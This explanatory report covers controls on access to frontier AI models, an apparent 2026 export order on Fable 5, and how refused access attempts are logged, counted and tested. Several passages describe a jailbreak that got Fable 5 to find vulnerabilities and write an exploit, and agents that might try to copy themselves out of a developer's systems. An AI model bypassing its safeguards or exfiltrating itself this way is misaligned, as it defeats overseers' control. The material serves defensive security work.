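In its cyber programme, Anthropic asks cloud customers to open an Anthropic account as well. The customer then runs a command in the cloud account to prove that they administer it. This links the verified organisation to the account that will send the requests. A security firm may use the model for its clients after a separate approval, but under the "managed service" option the clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

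The company had already extended its rules to cover who owned its customers. It did not sell to China, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries in other countries. So in September 2025 it excluded any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever that organisation operated.

Ownership is harder to check than an address. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm there. If "indirectly" means multiplying the shares, the Beijing company owns 36 per cent of the firm, and the firm may use the model. If it means following majority control from one company to the next, the firm is excluded. A firm's eligibility can also change overnight when someone sells shares.

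When a cloud company resells access to a model, it holds the contract and the billing records. Unless the developer gets that information or makes customers verify themselves separately, the developer has to trust the cloud company to find out who owns each customer.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own staff. Anthropic then switched off both models for everyone.

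The reason, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was that the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Ordinary sign-up information would not have shown whom the order barred. A Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Boston may have the same employer, type of bank card and internet address as an American colleague. The order barred the Canadian but not a French colleague with permanent residence because, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the regulations treat people as foreign only if they are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents.

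Identity documents would have solved only part of the problem. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had updated its privacy policy that month to let it require government ID, such as a passport or driver's licence, "in certain circumstances". But a driver's licence does not prove citizenship, and a foreign passport does not show whether its holder is a US resident.

Even a perfect check at sign-up would have missed people who used Fable 5 through someone else's software. National Law Review (2026) pointed out that companies had built the model into internal tools, automated agents and other systems. If a hospital's scheduling program uses Fable 5, the request comes from the hospital's account, so Anthropic cannot tell whether the nurse using the program is American or Filipino. Only the hospital could enforce the rule in that case, and it might not have known which model its software supplier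 was using.

Anthropic had no reliable test for nationality, so it risked either letting in people the government had barred or shutting out people who were still allowed. It refused everyone, which gave a false allow rate of zero and a false deny rate of 100 per cent. Its own staff were probably the exception, since as their employer it would have had personnel records and could have applied the order to each of them with an ordinary attribute rule.

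The way access was restored supports this reading. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It removed Mythos 5's licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. More than 100 US institutions could then use the model. Anthropic no longer had to know a user's nationality, only whether the account belonged to a listed organisation, which it had been checking since April.

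Fable 5 was a public product with no such list. It stayed offline until the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got it back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

### What the government feared

Official and press accounts give several reasons for the order. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's first letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

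Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

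If those results are right, an attacker blocked from using Fable 5 could still have found everything in the Amazon report elsewhere. But the results come from the company that wanted the order lifted, and they cover only what one technique had revealed by then. A determined intelligence service might have got more out of the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later defended the decision. S&P Global quotes him as saying that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model.

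Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### Is an answer an export?

The legal dispute is about the difference between holding a model and using it. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule clearly fits a foreign employee who works directly with the weights. The June order applied the same idea to someone who types a question and reads the reply.

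The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this novel. The export bureau had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau lacked it.

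The best argument for the government's position is distillation. If a foreign laboratory can train an imitation of a model on enough of its answers, access to the answers may eventually amount to access to the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay questions this argument by comparing the case with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct source code from them. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

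The comparison with software seems right for a person who asks a few questions, but much less so for a company that sends millions. A rule aimed at distillation would have to look at the volume and pattern of requests, which a developer can measure. The senders' nationality would matter little.

### How many people to let in

Defenders and attackers both need a model to find software flaws. Each newly approved organisation can repair its own software, but its staff might misuse the model and someone might steal its logins. If each organisation has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview when only a small group had permission to use it.

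Semafor reported that US officials objected to Anthropic's release of Mythos to partners they considered too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A government may have intelligence about a customer that a developer's vetting team lacks, which is a good reason to involve it in vetting for the most dangerous tier.

Defenders left off the list are at a disadvantage, however, and attackers can use other models. After the June order, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to withdraw it. They thought it could help US adversaries more than it hurt them, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026). The first Glasswing partners found 10,000 flaws, which gives this view some support. Those partners were mostly large organisations, and a small water company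 with an outdated control system might benefit more from help finding flaws than Apple does.

Selective access also gives developers influence over the cybersecurity industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm that waits months for approval may lose clients to an approved rival. From late June, the US government also influenced who got access, as OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of partners at the government's request. European officials and other allies complained to Washington about their new dependence on its decisions.

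Opening applications to everyone and publishing the criteria partly addresses this complaint. A small firm in Portugal can then apply, but it still has to satisfy an American company and, for the top tier, the American government too. Letting more customers query a model is also easier to defend than giving them its weights would be, because the developer can close the account of a vetted customer who turns out to be dishonest. Anthropic stores all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, so it can also examine what such a customer recently asked.

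### Outside testers

Independent evaluators often need more access than any customer gets. Those testing whether a model could help build a weapon must test it without its safeguards. Evaluators who see only prompts and responses may also misjudge why the model behaves as it does.

Outside testers' work on Fable 5 shows why a developer might accept the risk. Anthropic ran a programme that paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that switches off all of a model's safeguards. They spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Because the institute is foreign, the June order, as worded, shut out one of the most successful testers of the safeguards that had worried the government.

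*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out what could go wrong when a developer lets in outside testers. The report, published by the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, draws on the views of 39 experts. It describes three levels of access. At AL1, testers can only ask questions and read the answers. At AL2, they can also see some of the model's workings, such as token probabilities, or fine-tune it. AL3 gives them full access to the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents.

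The researchers then rated how much each type of access contributes to each of eight risks. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access makes a meaningful difference, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. The table shows five of the risks, with a dash where the researchers gave no rating.

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the job |
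|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Settings and system prompts | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Evaluation results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Connected tools and software | – | – | Medium | – | High |
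| Computing hardware | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Permission to change a model's internals gets the worst ratings, because a tester could plant a hidden behaviour that affects every later user. Hurel and colleagues call asking the model questions and seeing evaluation results the least risky types of access overall. That is debatable, because each has a "high" rating and access to settings has none. They describe the ratings as indicative and expect others to revise them.

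The "high" rating for bypassing safeguards by asking questions is a poor reason to keep testers out of a public model, because every paying customer can try the same thing and testers have usually agreed to report what works. The ratings for access to internals matter more, because ordinary customers don't have that access and a leak could be permanent. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers without limiting what they could do with the files, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

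Hurel and colleagues recommend that testers examine weights inside secure hardware from which they cannot export files. This arrangement is similar to the permitted interfaces that RAND proposed for a developer's own staff, and the output limits described earlier would suit it. It would have prevented the LLaMA leak, which began after researchers received complete copies of the weights.

The other main recommendation is that testers' credentials expire automatically when the work ends, as in the earlier rule for contractors. Otherwise, a tester could keep altering the model after the developer has stopped watching. An expiry date is also one of the easiest attributes for a system to verify, because the check requires only a clock.

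## How refused access attempts are recorded and counted

Suppose an outside tester's credentials expire on a Friday, but the tester's script keeps requesting the model all weekend. The system correctly refuses every request and has logged thousands of refusals by Monday. The developer could then truthfully report "thousands of unauthorised attempts blocked", even though none of them was an attack. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know which refusals the system recorded, which of those were labelled "unauthorised", and whether repeated attempts were counted once or each time.

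### What the log records

When an enforcement point refuses a request, it returns an error and the logging software writes a record. NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue from which RAND adapted its SL3 standard, lists six things that each record must establish. Sumo Logic's *AWS CloudTrail Logs* gives a sample record of a refusal that covers all six. The sample comes from CloudTrail, the logging service of the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS).

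| What NIST requires | What the sample record contains |
|---|---|
| Type of event | A request to read the account's password rules |
| Time | 13 July 2017, 18:21:12 |
| Place | AWS's identity service, in a western US region |
| Source | The internet address 34.87.4.6 |
| Outcome | The error code "AccessDenied" |
| Identity | The user "bsmith" and the access key used |

CloudTrail gives every event its own ID. If a refused user tries again a second later, CloudTrail adds another record, so retries count separately unless someone groups them afterwards.

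Some refused attempts are never logged. According to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, the service by default records management events, such as changes to settings, but not data events, which include reading a stored file. A developer that stored its weights in AWS and kept this default would have no CloudTrail record of anyone trying to read them. NIST accepts that an organisation may log file access only in specific circumstances, because logging all of it can slow a system down. That reason is weak for a weight store, which may receive only about one request a minute.

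Even with data events turned on, the log misses some refused attempts. Companies often keep valuable files in a separate AWS account, and anyone outside that account has to request a role in it. If AWS refuses the request, it does not record the refusal in that account's log. Someone could therefore try to find a usable role from their own account without adding to the developer's count. AWS may also leave out some unauthenticated requests because they are too malformed to be mistaken for legitimate ones.

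Records can also be lost later. NIST lists overwriting the oldest records as one possible response when log storage fills up. To guard against deliberate deletion, NIST describes a rule that two people must approve any deletion.

### Reason codes

Most systems attach a code to each refusal. Auth0 handles logins for other companies, and its *Metrics* lists the codes the service uses to detect credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries passwords stolen elsewhere.

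| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `f` | Failed login |
| `fu` | Failed login, invalid username |
| `fp` | Failed login, invalid password |
| `pwd_leak` | Attempted login with a leaked password |
| `limit_wc` | Address blocked after more than 10 failed logins to one account |
| `limit_sul` | User blocked after more than 20 logins a minute from one address |
| `limit_mu` | Address blocked after more than 100 failed logins or more than 50 sign-up attempts |

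The first four codes describe attempts, but the last three describe blocks that the system imposed because of earlier attempts. If someone enters 11 wrong passwords for one account, the log could contain 11 `fp` entries and one `limit_wc`, and a program that counted rows would report 12 attempts. An employee who has forgotten a password produces the same `fp` code as a thief who is guessing. Auth0 looks for patterns of these codes within a single hour. It warns customers not to build software that depends on the current definitions, which may change.

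Limits on guessing also affect the count. NIST requires a limit on consecutive failed logins but lets each organisation choose the number and the response, such as temporarily locking the account. Suppose a script guesses one wrong password a second. A system with no limit would record 3,600 refusals an hour, while one that locks the account for 15 minutes after five failures, and does not log guesses made during the lock, would record about 20.

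Codes for authorisation failures often give less detail. "AccessDenied" can apply both to a researcher whose permission lapsed yesterday and to a salesperson who never had any. NIST suggests that organisations consider recording which access rule the system applied, which would make it much easier to distinguish these cases.

### How a refusal becomes "unauthorised"

Someone then has to decide which error codes count as refused attempts. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, publishes a widely used benchmark for AWS that includes a filter for "unauthorized API calls". Prowler's *A log metric filter and alarm does not exist* gives a version that adds 1 to the total whenever an error code ends in "UnauthorizedOperation" or begins with "AccessDenied". The version in Tenable's *4.1 Ensure unauthorized API calls are monitored* leaves out requests from AWS's own log-delivery service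 and HeadBucket requests, which check whether a storage area exists and whether the user can access it.

These exclusions remove a lot of harmless noise, but a company's total can fall when it updates the filter, even if the same people make the same requests. For example, some software sends a HeadBucket request before every download. If 100 of a month's 300 matching refusals came from these checks, the total under the new filter would be 200.

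The filter also misses failures that the system records differently. A failed login shown in Logpoint's *AWS CloudTrail Log Reference* has the word "Failure" in another field and no error code, so neither version would count it. AWS has a separate alarm for failed logins to its management console. A company that reports only the "unauthorised" figure may therefore leave out attempts to guess passwords.

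Large systems then summarise the records. AWS's *Aggregating data events* describes five-minute summaries that count events by action, by file store or by user. In one example, a single summary covers 1,000 uploads, split 800, 150 and 50 across three stores. AWS may deliver a summary late or correct it afterwards, so a monthly total can change after someone has reported it. NIST requires that summarising leave the original records and their order intact, so an investigator can recount them by a different rule.

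### One month at the hypothetical developer

The 800-person developer's weight store receives 40,000 requests in a month, including login attempts, and refuses 1,200 of them. An analyst reviews the log and finds four causes for the refusals.

| Who made the requests | Refusals | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One automated job | 900 | Its token expired, and it retried every minute for 15 hours |
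| 20 staff | 240 | Their permission had lapsed |
| 16 staff | 48 | They asked for something outside their role |
| One outsider | 12 | The outsider tried one leaked password on 12 employees' accounts |

The developer can turn these records into four different measures:

- Raw refusals: R = the number of requests the system refused and recorded
- Refusals per thousand requests = 1,000 × R ÷ N, where N is the number of all requests
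- Distinct incidents = the number of groups left after combining related refusals by a stated rule
- Block rate = B ÷ (B + S), where B is the number of unauthorised attempts blocked and S is the number known to have succeeded

R is 1,200, or 30 refusals per thousand requests. Without the broken job there would have been 300 refusals among 39,100 requests, or about 8 per thousand. A rate makes it easier to compare a busy month with a quiet one, but it should be reported with the number of requests. *What is failed login rate, and how do you measure it*, a guide from the data-analysis company Metabase, notes that a 50 per cent failure rate means little with 10 attempts but a great deal with 100,000.

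The number of incidents depends on how the analyst groups the retries. One rule combines refusals with the same account and cause, and starts a new incident after an hour without a refusal. If each employee made all their attempts in one sitting, the job counts as 1 incident, the staff as 20 and 16, and the outsider as 12, because the outsider used a different account each time, for a total of 49. Grouping failed logins by internet address instead combines the outsider's attempts into one incident and reduces the total to 38. If the analyst also replaces the one-hour gap with fixed clock hours, the job, which ran from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m., becomes 15 incidents and the total rises to 52.

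Grouping by address is probably the best of these rules for this month, but an outsider could defeat it by using 12 addresses. Metabase recommends writing down whichever rule a company chooses and applying it to both the numerator and the denominator of any rate. Otherwise, a company might divide 38 incidents by 40,000 ungrouped requests and get a number with no clear meaning.

The developer now has to fill in a line in its annual security report labelled "attempts blocked". At least three answers are honest.

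| Figure | What it counts | A clearer way to report it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | Every refusal | "The weight store refused 1,200 requests." |
| 60 | The outsider, and staff acting outside their role | "The weight store refused 60 requests from people who had never had the necessary permission." |
| 12 | The outsider alone | "The weight store refused 12 login attempts by someone outside the company." |

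The largest of these figures for the same month is 100 times the smallest. Anyone can reproduce the 1,200 from the log without making a judgement. The 60 depends on the analyst's view that the staff with lapsed permissions were trying to do their jobs, which may not be true of all 20. The log entries for an employee who had left the project and kept trying to open its weights would look much the same. The 12 is closest to what most readers would understand by "attempts blocked".

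The CIS filter could produce a fourth total. If the store recorded expired tokens under a separate code and failed logins without an error code, the filter would count only the 240 and the 48. The company would then report 288 unauthorised requests, none of them from the outsider.

The choice also affects the block rate. Suppose the developer later discovers that a former contractor opened files three times that month. The block rate is then 99.8 per cent if B is 1,200, 95 per cent if B is 60, and 80 per cent if B is 12. The 80 per cent figure is the fairest, because B and S then both count attempts by people outside the company. When B is 1,200, the count includes retries, so a broken job that retries often enough can bring the rate arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. All three rates leave out undiscovered successes.

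### Where the count fits among security measures

*Measurement Guide for Information Security Volume 1* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024; NIST SP 800-55) divides security measures into four types. The examples here apply these types to the weight store.

| Type | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Whether controls are in place | The share of servers holding weights that log refused requests |
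| Effectiveness | How well the controls work | The block rate |
| Efficiency | How quickly the controls give useful feedback and people act on it | The average time between a refusal and someone investigating it |
| Impact | The effect on the organisation's goals and costs | The cost of staff time lost to refusals |

A raw count of refusals does not fit well into any of these types. It is weak evidence of implementation, since a system that records 1,200 refusals must have a working check and log. It does not measure effectiveness, although companies tend to present it that way, because that requires a comparison with the intended result and the count leaves out requests that got through. The block rate at least has the form of such a comparison.

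The company can also use the count to calculate other measures if it groups repeated refusals by person. The earlier calculation assumed that a wrong refusal wastes $100 of a researcher's time, but someone who clicks the same button 12 times loses little more time than someone who clicks it once. If the 20 people with lapsed permissions all still needed access, counting each person once gives an estimated cost of $2,000, which is more realistic than the $24,000 from counting all 240 refusals separately.

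Schroeder and colleagues recommend documenting each measure in a standard form. For the figure of 60, the developer might write:

- Measure: number of refused requests from people who had never had the necessary permission.
- Scope: the weight store, including its login page, but not training data or the public service.
- Formula: refusals for a request outside the person's role, plus failed logins from outside the company.
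- Data source: the store's access log and the personnel database.
- Period: one calendar month, counted a week after it ends to allow for corrections.
- Target: none.

The form normally includes a target, but one is hard to set here because the company does not decide how many outsiders try to get in. An expected range would be more useful. The guide also advises that, where possible, someone other than the data's owner should collect it. This is sensible here because a security manager whose bonus depended on "attempts blocked" would have an obvious reason to prefer the higher count of 1,200.

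The form also helps whoever receives the figure. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a measure reported without context can have unintended consequences. A board that sees only "1,200 attempts blocked" might pay for better defences against intruders, even though the quickest way to reduce the number is to renew one expired token.

### What needs a separate count

A developer should count refusals at the weight store separately from those in its other systems. Its public service might refuse two million requests a month because customers exceeded their usage limits, connected from unsupported countries or asked about forbidden subjects. If refusals at the weight store doubled from 1,200 to 2,400, the combined total would rise by only 0.06 per cent. Refusals for training data also need their own count, preferably split into attempts to read the data and attempts to change it, since an attempt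 to change it could be sabotage.

Refusals are hard to define for a public service. For example, when Fable 5's classifiers pass a request to an older model, Anthropic could reasonably count that request as either blocked or served.

People and programs also need separate counts, because they behave differently after a refusal. Most people give up or ask for help after a few tries, whereas the broken job repeated its request 900 times. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes a field that records the type of identity that made a request and the credentials it used, which often lets an analyst separate people from programs automatically.

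Refusals are harder to classify when they come from AI agents, programs in which a model chooses its own actions. An agent that cannot open one file may look for another copy or try a different tool, and each variation adds a refusal that does not look like a retry. If the developer runs 500 agents, each makes 200 requests a day, and the system refuses 1 per cent, the result is 1,000 refusals a day, nearly as many as the weight store recorded in the whole month. Most would probably be clumsy attempts to finish an assigned task, but a few might be more serious, such as a model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems.

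If an agent uses an engineer's credentials, the log records the agent's refused requests under the engineer's name. The developer should give each agent its own identity and record which person started it. An analyst can then count agents' refused requests separately and still know whom to ask about a strange one.

### What a count of refusals is good for

Refusal counts are most reliable for finding permissions that do not work. In the example month, the broken job and the lapsed permissions caused 1,140 of the 1,200 refusals, or 95 per cent, and an administrator could fix both in an afternoon. AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon CloudWatch* recommends an alarm for unauthorised calls because it helps to reveal application errors and "might reduce time to detect malicious activity", and rates the lack of one as a low-severity problem.

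Refusals can also reveal someone probing the system, if the analyst looks for the right pattern. Trying one password on many accounts is called password spraying, and it avoids limits on failed logins because each account gets only one or two attempts. The outsider's 12 attempts would barely change a company-wide failure rate. Metabase suggests searching instead for any single address that fails to log in to ten or more accounts within a day. This search would have found the outsider if all the attempts came from one address on the same day, but it would miss someone who tried three accounts a day. A ranked list can also hide a small attack. AWS (2024) announced a ready-made security dashboard that shows the most frequent access-denied events. On such a list, the broken job would come first, and the outsider would come last or not appear at all.

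Sudden changes are easier to detect automatically. Schroeder and colleagues suggest calculating an average and setting an acceptable range around it using the standard deviation, a measure of how much a number usually varies. If the store refuses an average of 300 requests a month with a standard deviation of 40, a range of two standard deviations runs from 220 to 380, so the 1,200 refusals would set off an alarm. But if the outsider's 12 attempts had come in an otherwise average month, the total would have been 312, which is within the range and would not have set off the alarm.

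Unusual activity is easier to spot when refused attempts are counted over shorter periods and in narrower categories. Twelve failed logins from outside the company in one hour would stand out if the usual number was zero. AWS (2025) extended CloudTrail's automatic detection to data events in November 2025. CloudTrail learns the normal pattern of access to stored data and flags departures from it, such as a surge in deletions or a rise in errors.

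Users can also help interpret the count. NIST's catalogue includes an optional control in which the system shows users, at each login, the number of failed attempts on their account since their last successful login. With this control, each of the 12 employees would have seen a failure they did not remember, and only one of them would have needed to report it.

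## What a count of blocked attempts shows, and how to test the controls instead

In the example month, the hypothetical developer's weight store refused 12 login attempts by an outsider. A second outsider, other than the former contractor mentioned earlier, could have stolen a session token from a serving engineer's laptop and used it once to copy the final weights. Because the token was valid, the system would have allowed the request and logged it as the engineer's own work, and the theft could have gone unnoticed.

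### Intruders who got in

At the end of a month, a developer knows of 12 blocked attempts and no successful ones, so it reports a block rate of 100 per cent. Investigators later discover a theft that took place that month, and the rate falls.

| How the developer counts | Blocked | Known to have succeeded | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By attempt, before discovering the theft | 12 | 0 | 100% |
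| By attempt, after discovering it | 12 | 1 | 92% |
| By intruder, after discovering it | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Counting by intruder is fairest, because the 12 guesses were all part of one attack and the developer mainly cares whether anyone got the weights. But two intruders are too few for a reliable percentage, and there may have been an undetected third.

Thefts that bypass the weight store, such as copying a forgotten checkpoint, don't appear in the counts of either blocked or successful attempts. The reported block rate can therefore only overstate the true rate, and it does so most when intruders are good at hiding.

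### Counts that rise while security gets worse

If attackers make N attempts and the controls stop a share q of them, the system blocks Nq attempts and lets through N(1 − q). A log of refusals gives only the product Nq. The table shows invented figures for three years.

| | Attempts | Share stopped | Blocked | Got in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 99% | 990 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |
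| Year 3 | 3,000 | 90% | 2,700 | 300 |

From the first year to the second, successful attempts rise tenfold, but blocked attempts fall by only 9 per cent. In the third year, attackers make more attempts, and the company can report a record number blocked even though 30 times as many succeed as in the first year.

Muller (2025), in *A New Way to Think About Metrics in Security Operations*, lists the number of incidents a team handles as a figure that is good to measure but not to optimise, because defenders can't control how many attackers target them. Better security can even lower the count. If the developer moved the weight store's login page off the public internet, outsiders could no longer guess passwords there, and the number of blocked guesses would fall from thousands a year to none.

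The total also depends on which refusals the system logs. A team whose managers judge it by "attempts blocked" could easily raise its score by recording more types of event, leaving a broken job running, or no longer locking accounts after five wrong passwords. In the earlier example of a guessing script, removing the lockout would multiply the count by 180 and give the script 180 times as many chances to guess the password.

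Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described similar incentives in security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks for attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, he warned that analysts judged by how many alerts they process may dismiss alerts as false alarms instead of investigating them. If managers count detection rules, analysts may write as many as possible, including ineffective ones.

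A small study, *Mismatched SOCs* by Gwavava and Morin, gives this some support. It ranked 11 student analysts at a university's security centre in two ways. One ranking combined four common measures: the time taken to resolve alerts, the number resolved, the number of severe ones, and the time spent on false alarms. The other used the manager's ratings of qualities such as diligence, problem solving and teamwork. The two analysts ranked lowest on the measures came second and fourth in the manager's ranking. Across all 11, the correlation between the rankings, calculated from the published scores, is close to zero.

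The manager's opinion is also an imperfect standard, and the ratings covered things the four measures were not meant to capture, such as mentoring. Gwavava and Morin inferred that analysts had an incentive to chase scores but did not observe anyone doing so.

### What defenders can still learn from refusals

Critics of these counts would still let defenders keep them. Chismon accepts that a manager may track the number of alerts from week to week, provided nobody reports it outside the team or uses it to judge analysts. Muller finds incident counts useful for understanding workload and burnout. Schroeder and colleagues point out that tracking a measure over time is more informative than taking a single reading.

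A trend in refusals is better evidence about attackers than about controls. If the developer counts in the same way in two months,

B₂ ÷ B₁ = (N₂ ÷ N₁) × (q₂ ÷ q₁).

Suppose the controls stopped at least 90 per cent of attempts in the first month. Even if they stopped every attempt in the second, that improvement alone would raise the count of blocked attempts by at most about 11 per cent. If the count doubled, most of the increase must have come from more attempts. A sudden fall to zero also deserves investigation, because the logging software may have failed.

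Reason codes can be more useful than the total. If someone enters an engineer's correct password but does not have the hardware key, the system refuses the login, and the security team learns that the password has probably leaked. It can call the engineer and change the password that day. The team learns more from that refusal than from the 900 caused by the job with the expired token, but a monthly total counts every refusal equally.

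### Seeded tests

Defenders can measure what share of attempts the controls stop by running seeded tests, which are unauthorised access attempts they make themselves. They know how many tests they ran, so the calculation includes every test that got through.

Suppose each test has the same probability p of getting through and the tests are independent. The probability that the system stops all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does stop them all, p is probably small, but it may not be zero. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a perfect result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

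(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

| Tests, all stopped | Exact upper limit on p | 3 ÷ n |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the controls block all 60 test attempts, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 5 per cent of such attempts would succeed. But at that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would still have a 64 per cent chance of getting in at least once. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5 per cent, the developer would need about 1,170 tests without a failure.

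For simple rules, the developer can test every case, so it doesn't need the statistics. Its five roles, five types of asset and six actions (read, change, run, fine-tune, copy and delete) make 150 combinations. The system should allow 13 and refuse 137, and a program could check them all in seconds. The test should include the 13 allowed requests, because a system that refused everyone would pass a test made up only of forbidden ones. The program should mark its requests as tests. Otherwise, 60 refused test requests could raise the month's count of blocked attempts from 12 to 72.

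The assumptions behind the 3/n limit don't hold for real attackers. Access control software normally gives the same answer to the same request, so running one test 60 times provides little more information than running it once. The tests have to differ, but then they no longer have the same probability of success.

Attackers also do not choose their methods at random. If one of 1,000 possible routes to the weights were open, sixty tests of randomly chosen routes would have a 94 per cent chance of missing it. The limit of 5 per cent would be correct, since only 0.1 per cent of the routes would be open, but an attacker who found the open one would get in every time. Attackers can also learn from each refusal, or wait for an administrator to make a mistake after the tests end. The limit therefore applies to attempts like the ones tested, and is little evidence of how often a determined thief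 would succeed.

The quality of the tests matters as much as their number. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of fake phishing emails that companies send to their own staff. A badly designed email may produce a better score because it is easy to spot, but the company learns less about how staff would respond to a convincing one.

### Red teams and trial thefts

A red team is a group of security specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission. They can look for the weakest route and change tactics when an attack fails, which a fixed list of tests doesn't allow.

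RAND's benchmarks require harder tests at each security level. At SL2, an accredited outside company must test the system before the developer considers it secure. At SL3, a well-funded, elite outside team also gets the system's design and code, along with employee credentials so that it can attempt what an insider might. The team can ask for any further access that would let it test another part of the system. At SL4, the team's members also need a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, and a red team tests the building's physical security.

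Giving the attackers a head start makes sense because a developer cannot rely on every outer defence holding. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should protect the weights even if all the others fail. Red teams test each layer separately, and if one fails, the developer has to treat the whole system's security as having failed. An ordinary outside attack might never reach the inner layers, so a serious fault there could go unnoticed for years.

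Red teams are much better at finding faults than at estimating how often attacks succeed. Each exercise is expensive, so a developer may run only a few. If three teams all fail to steal the weights, the exact version of the earlier formula gives an upper limit of 63 per cent on the next team's chance of success. A report that the red team "did not reach the weights" means little unless it also states the team's budget, time and starting access.

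In a purple-team exercise, attackers and defenders work together openly. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* reports Chismon's view that red teams imitate real attacks more accurately because they work in secret, but purple teams can often give better value. Purple teams spend no time hiding, so they can try more routes.

RAND's SL4 benchmark adds two kinds of trial theft, both of which start inside the protected area:

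- In an automated trial, software in the area continually tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. Some specialists call this blue-dye testing.
- In a manual trial, people start from the server that holds the weights and look for creative ways to get information out. The developer then closes any routes they find.

These trials can detect a faulty cable or network setting that a test of the login page would miss. They should use a file of random numbers, because a successful trial with real weights would leak them. They can also measure how much data gets out, which is more useful than recording only that a control failed. If a server has an output limit of 400 KB an hour but a trial theft extracts 4 MB in an hour, the time needed to copy a 1 TB model falls from 285 years to about 29.

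### Why most alarms are false

A thief with a stolen token passes the access check, so the developer needs another way to notice the theft. One option is an anomaly alarm, like CloudTrail's automatic detection of unusual activity, but even a very accurate alarm can be wrong nearly every time it goes off.

Suppose that in a later month, 4 of the weight store's 40,000 requests come from an intruder with a valid login. The alarm flags 99 per cent of malicious requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones.

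| | Requests | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4 | 3.96 |
| Harmless | 39,996 | 399.96 |
| Total | 40,000 | 403.92 |

The share of alarms that are real is 3.96 ÷ 403.92, or about 1 in 100. In general, if r is the share of requests that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate,

P(malicious, given an alarm) = rd ÷ [rd + (1 − r)f].

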